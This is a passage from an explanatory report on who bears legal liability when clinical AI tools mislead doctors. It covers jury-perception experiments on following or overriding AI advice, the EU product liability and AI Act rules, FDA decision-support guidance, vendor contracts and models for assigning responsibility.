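Most malpractice claims settle, but both sides bargain with the likely verdict in mind. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) therefore studies how 2,000 American adults judged an invented case. An AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 milligrams or an unusual 4,500. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning a lower risk of liability.

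Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added Germans because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors from four German university hospitals.

| The doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
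|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepts unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the German doctors' second rating, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. When the advice was unusual, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made little difference to the rating. Tacconelli and colleagues say that their American results replicate the earlier ones, and the pattern is the same, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two studies recruited people through different survey platforms, so the smaller gap may not reflect a change in public opinion.

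Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied verdicts instead of ratings, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about two radiologists who had each missed something on a scan, in one case bleeding in the brain and in the other an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. For the brain scan, the university reports these results:

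| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also found no bleeding | half |
| AI also found no bleeding, with its error rate | one-third |
| AI found the bleeding | nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but was much more likely to lose the lawsuit if the software had been right. The error rate in the third row is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is perfect, and that once they know it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it.

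In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, the radiologist again overlooked bleeding that the AI had found. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did so if he had read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

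These participants read a short text and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. Bernstein says in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that perceptions of AI are changing quickly along with the technology, so jurors' attitudes may shift too. Still, the experiments all indicate that disagreeing with the software is risky for a doctor, at least when its advice is conventional or turns out to be right.

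### What this encourages doctors to do

Suppose a doctor examines 100 patients flagged for sepsis and correctly estimates a 98 per cent chance in each case that the alert is false. If he dismisses all 100 alerts, about two patients will have untreated sepsis, and these are the cases that jurors judge most harshly. If he accepts them all, about 98 patients will take antibiotics unnecessarily. Any patient harmed by the drugs would have to sue a doctor who followed standard advice, which participants considered the most reasonable thing to do. The hip patient's doctor is in the same position, even though he never asked her a question.

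The legal incentive therefore reinforces automation bias and discourages the overrides that human review is supposed to produce. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors calculate their liability case by case, but think malpractice norms can influence them through hospital policies and insurers. They also point out that none of this shows whether a hospital should buy such software, because every version of their case assumed the hospital already used it.

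A hospital could weaken the incentive by measuring its alerts' local error rate, so that a jury learns that four in five were false. It could also let doctors record a first opinion before they see the score. Recording an opinion first suits a radiologist reading one scan better than a doctor covering three wards, and a sepsis alert delayed until the doctor records an opinion may arrive too late.

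### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has made claims against developers easier. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that under Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), software counts as a product even if the customer uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

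The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states had until the same date to adopt them. In late October, Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft. If the hip patient's hospital installed its model in 2025, the old directive, which does not mention software, would normally apply to her claim.

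Under the new rules, her claim against the developer would proceed in steps.

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as her alert, her prescriptions and the infection.
2. The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets.
3. The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds that evidence, if the software breaks mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. National Law Review lists these three grounds.
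4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.
5. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The third step may fail if the developer has already deleted the record of her score. The presumption applies to evidence "at its disposal", and the AI Act's basic rule lets a developer delete logs after six months, so a developer that has done so lawfully may have nothing to withhold. She normally has three years to sue from when she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the log could be gone before then, so she should ask for it at once.

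Under the directive, a developer also cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale, if the defect resulted from a software update or from the lack of an update needed for safety, according to Legal 500. A model that grows less accurate as the hospital's patients change could therefore become defective if the developer fails to update it. In most countries a developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence is unlikely to work here, because doctors have long known that steroids raise the white-cell count.

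The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). A delivery driver who loses income because of a false fraud score could not claim under it, nor could a patient whose only loss is the bill for a nursing home.

Britain may also start treating software and AI systems as products. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposed this in October 2026. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

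### The gap that the withdrawn directive left

The Product Liability Directive is aimed at developers, importers and sellers, and generally does not cover services. Ordinary negligence law therefore still governs the hospital's decisions about the threshold, the link to family doctors and the rota, without the directive's easier rules of proof for claimants. A hospital might count as a manufacturer if it substantially altered the software outside the developer's control, but choosing a threshold that the developer left for users to set would probably not be enough.

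The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help with fault-based claims, including those against deployers. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that the hospital had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the wrong output. The hip patient would still have had to prove the hospital's fault, but not how the missing prescriptions produced a score of 0.62.

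The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is divided and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison suits cases where a model is defective better than cases where a hospital uses a sound model badly, and the new product rules do not cover the latter.

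Italy has legislated on its own. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer. The decree also criminalises omitting required safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety.

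### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act sets duties in advance and divides them between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Xu and colleagues stress that these rules do not simply move responsibility to individual clinicians. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The hip patient's hospital chose which records to connect, so it might have breached that duty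 by leaving out family doctors' prescriptions. Her doctor arguably lacked support, but the act does not specify how much time a reviewer should have or how many wards they should cover. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Dennstädt and colleagues list an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights among hospitals' duties, but Article 27 requires one only in some cases. A public hospital would have to assess software for emergency triage, but not a sepsis alert that the act regulates as a medical device. A private warehouse company would not have to assess its staffing software.

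Because the EU postponed them, most of these duties start in December 2027 for staffing software and in August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A breach can then lead to a fine, payable to the state, not the patient. However, a patient could argue that a developer's breach of Article 14 means the software broke mandatory safety requirements, so a court should presume it was defective. A hospital's breach of Article 26 would not support that presumption, though a national court might treat it as evidence of negligence.

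### When American software is a medical device

In the United States, a developer's duties depend on whether its software is a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision support for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's slide deck *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) sets out these criteria.

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart tracing.
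2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision with recommendations, and does not issue a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Critics had complained that the 2022 version added conditions that were not in the law, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example,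 it would not enforce them against a tool that suggests a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors often disagree about whether only one option is appropriate, so developers will have some room to argue that their software qualifies.

The FDA is less lenient with software used for urgent decisions. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can qualify for leniency, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. It lists software that detects sepsis and sounds an alert as an example of a medical device.

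This classification also affects lawsuits. If software is not a device because the doctor can check its reasoning, the developer can argue in court that the doctor should have checked it. If it is a device with premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, federal law blocks most state-law claims against the manufacturer. Most AI devices go through a lighter review that compares them with an earlier product, which usually does not block these claims. No federal agency reviews warehouse staffing software before a company uses it.

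### How contracts move the loss

Even if a court makes the developer pay part of the compensation, the purchase contract may shift that cost back to the hospital. A disclaimer lists what the developer does not promise, such as accurate alerts. A liability cap limits what the developer can owe the hospital, often to about a year's fees. An indemnity commits one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

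Suppose the court awards the hip patient $1 million and finds the developer 60 per cent responsible and the hospital 40 per cent. The hospital pays her in full and then tries to recover the developer's share. The yearly fee is $150,000.

| Contract | Developer bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on liability | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Caps the developer's liability at one year's fees | $150,000 | $850,000 |
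| Hospital indemnifies the developer against patients' claims | $0 | $1,000,000 |

In a 2009 *JAMA* article, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in American contracts for health-record software. They objected that the clauses shifted liability to hospitals and clinicians even when they had followed the vendor's instructions. Individual customers can face similar terms. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by an AI agent.

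Developers can reasonably argue for some protection, because they do not control the threshold, the staffing or the records that a hospital connects, and one large award could bankrupt a small company. But under the last contract in the table, the developer pays nothing when an alert misleads someone, even though only the developer can rewrite the alert. A fairer contract would make the developer indemnify the hospital for faults in the model and its instructions, and the hospital indemnify the developer for faults in settings and staffing. Both would need enough insurance to cover these indemnities.

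These clauses bind only the hospital and the developer. The new EU directive bars a developer from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, so a European patient could still claim the full amount from the developer. The developer could then use the indemnity to recover the money from the hospital.

### Proposals for assigning responsibility

The proposals differ in who compensates the hip patient and who has to explain what happened to her.

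| Arrangement | Who pays her | What she must prove | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician responsible | The doctor or his insurer | The doctor's negligence | The doctor |
| Named owner | Whoever is liable under other rules | Whatever those rules require | The owner |
| Joint accountability | Any party that is liable, with shares settled later | Grounds for liability against at least one party | All parties |
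| Enterprise liability | The hospital | Negligence somewhere in her care | The hospital |
| No-fault compensation | A fund | That treatment caused the injury | Nobody, unless a separate body asks |

**The clinician.** The doctor is the only one of the three defendants who meets the patient and could ask about her tablets. Patients know who he is, and a professional tribunal can question him. If the law excused every doctor who followed an alert, doctors would have less reason to check. But Xu and colleagues describe a "responsibility paradox", in which the doctor remains accountable for decisions shaped by systems he did not design, cannot fully inspect and cannot control alone. He is also badly placed to correct an error that affects thousands of patients, and may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for those who could correct it. Holding the doctor responsible makes most sense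 for someone like Duke's emergency physician, who discusses each flagged patient with a nurse who has read the record, and little sense for a supervisor with two minutes for each transfer.

Under one approach, the hospital or warehouse company would name a manager for each model, who would approve its threshold, answer for its error rate and have the power to suspend it. British regulators have had a similar rule since 2016, which makes a named senior manager at a bank answerable for each important area. They can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. Naming an owner is inexpensive and establishes in advance who is responsible for noticing problems, but it does not compensate anyone. An owner without a budget or access to the developer's data would be another scapegoat, and a health system with 70 AI features might make one person responsible for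 20 of them. Duke shows that a hospital can assign such duties, but nobody has tested whether naming an owner reduces harm.

Bagave and colleagues propose making the parties jointly accountable for a decision, while other writers want to divide responsibilities clearly among them. The closest legal equivalent to joint accountability is joint and several liability, under which an injured patient can collect the whole sum from any liable defendant, who can then recover the others' shares from them. The patient doesn't have to argue over each defendant's share and is protected if one goes bankrupt. She must still prove that at least one of them is liable, and a rich hospital with a small share of the fault may end up paying for everyone.

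Under **enterprise liability**, the hospital would pay for negligence by anyone involved in its care, including independent contractors, and the individual doctor would not face the claim. NHS trusts in England already pay for their employed doctors' negligence. The main argument for enterprise liability is that it encourages prevention. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the 36,500 wrong flags a year leads to an injury costing $100,000, for a total of about $3.65 million a year. If a $500,000 link to family doctors would prevent a third of those injuries, it would save about $1.2 million a year, so a hospital that bears the whole cost has a good reason to buy it. Nobody has the same reason if the cost is spread across dozens of doctors' insurers.

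However, a hospital that pays for everything might restrict its doctors' freedom to disagree with the software. It would also pay for developers' faults unless its contracts let it recover the money, and it could use settlements to buy silence. The University of Michigan's experience suggests that a hospital can instead explain its mistakes and offer compensation early. In a 2010 study, Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters after the university's programme began. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

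**No-fault compensation.** New Zealand pays people for injuries caused by medical treatment without asking who was at fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. The hip patient would have to show that the antibiotics caused her infection and that the infection was not an ordinary consequence of treatment, but she would not have to prove fault in the threshold, the manual or the rota. The scheme suits injuries that nobody could have prevented, which a fault-based system leaves uncompensated.

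A patient who claims from a fund instead of suing would lose the power to obtain documents through a lawsuit, which the Lokken plaintiffs used to get them from UnitedHealth. New Zealand deals with this partly through a separate commissioner who investigates patients' complaints. A fund can also let careless developers avoid paying unless it recovers money from them. Public bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France pay some claims and then pursue manufacturers, according to Legal 500. In workers' compensation, insurers often charge employers more after a year of high claims. A fund for patients could do the same with hospitals and developers if it recorded which software each claim involved. The fund might then notice the same infections after the same alerts in several hospitals, even if no single hospital had enough cases to see the pattern.
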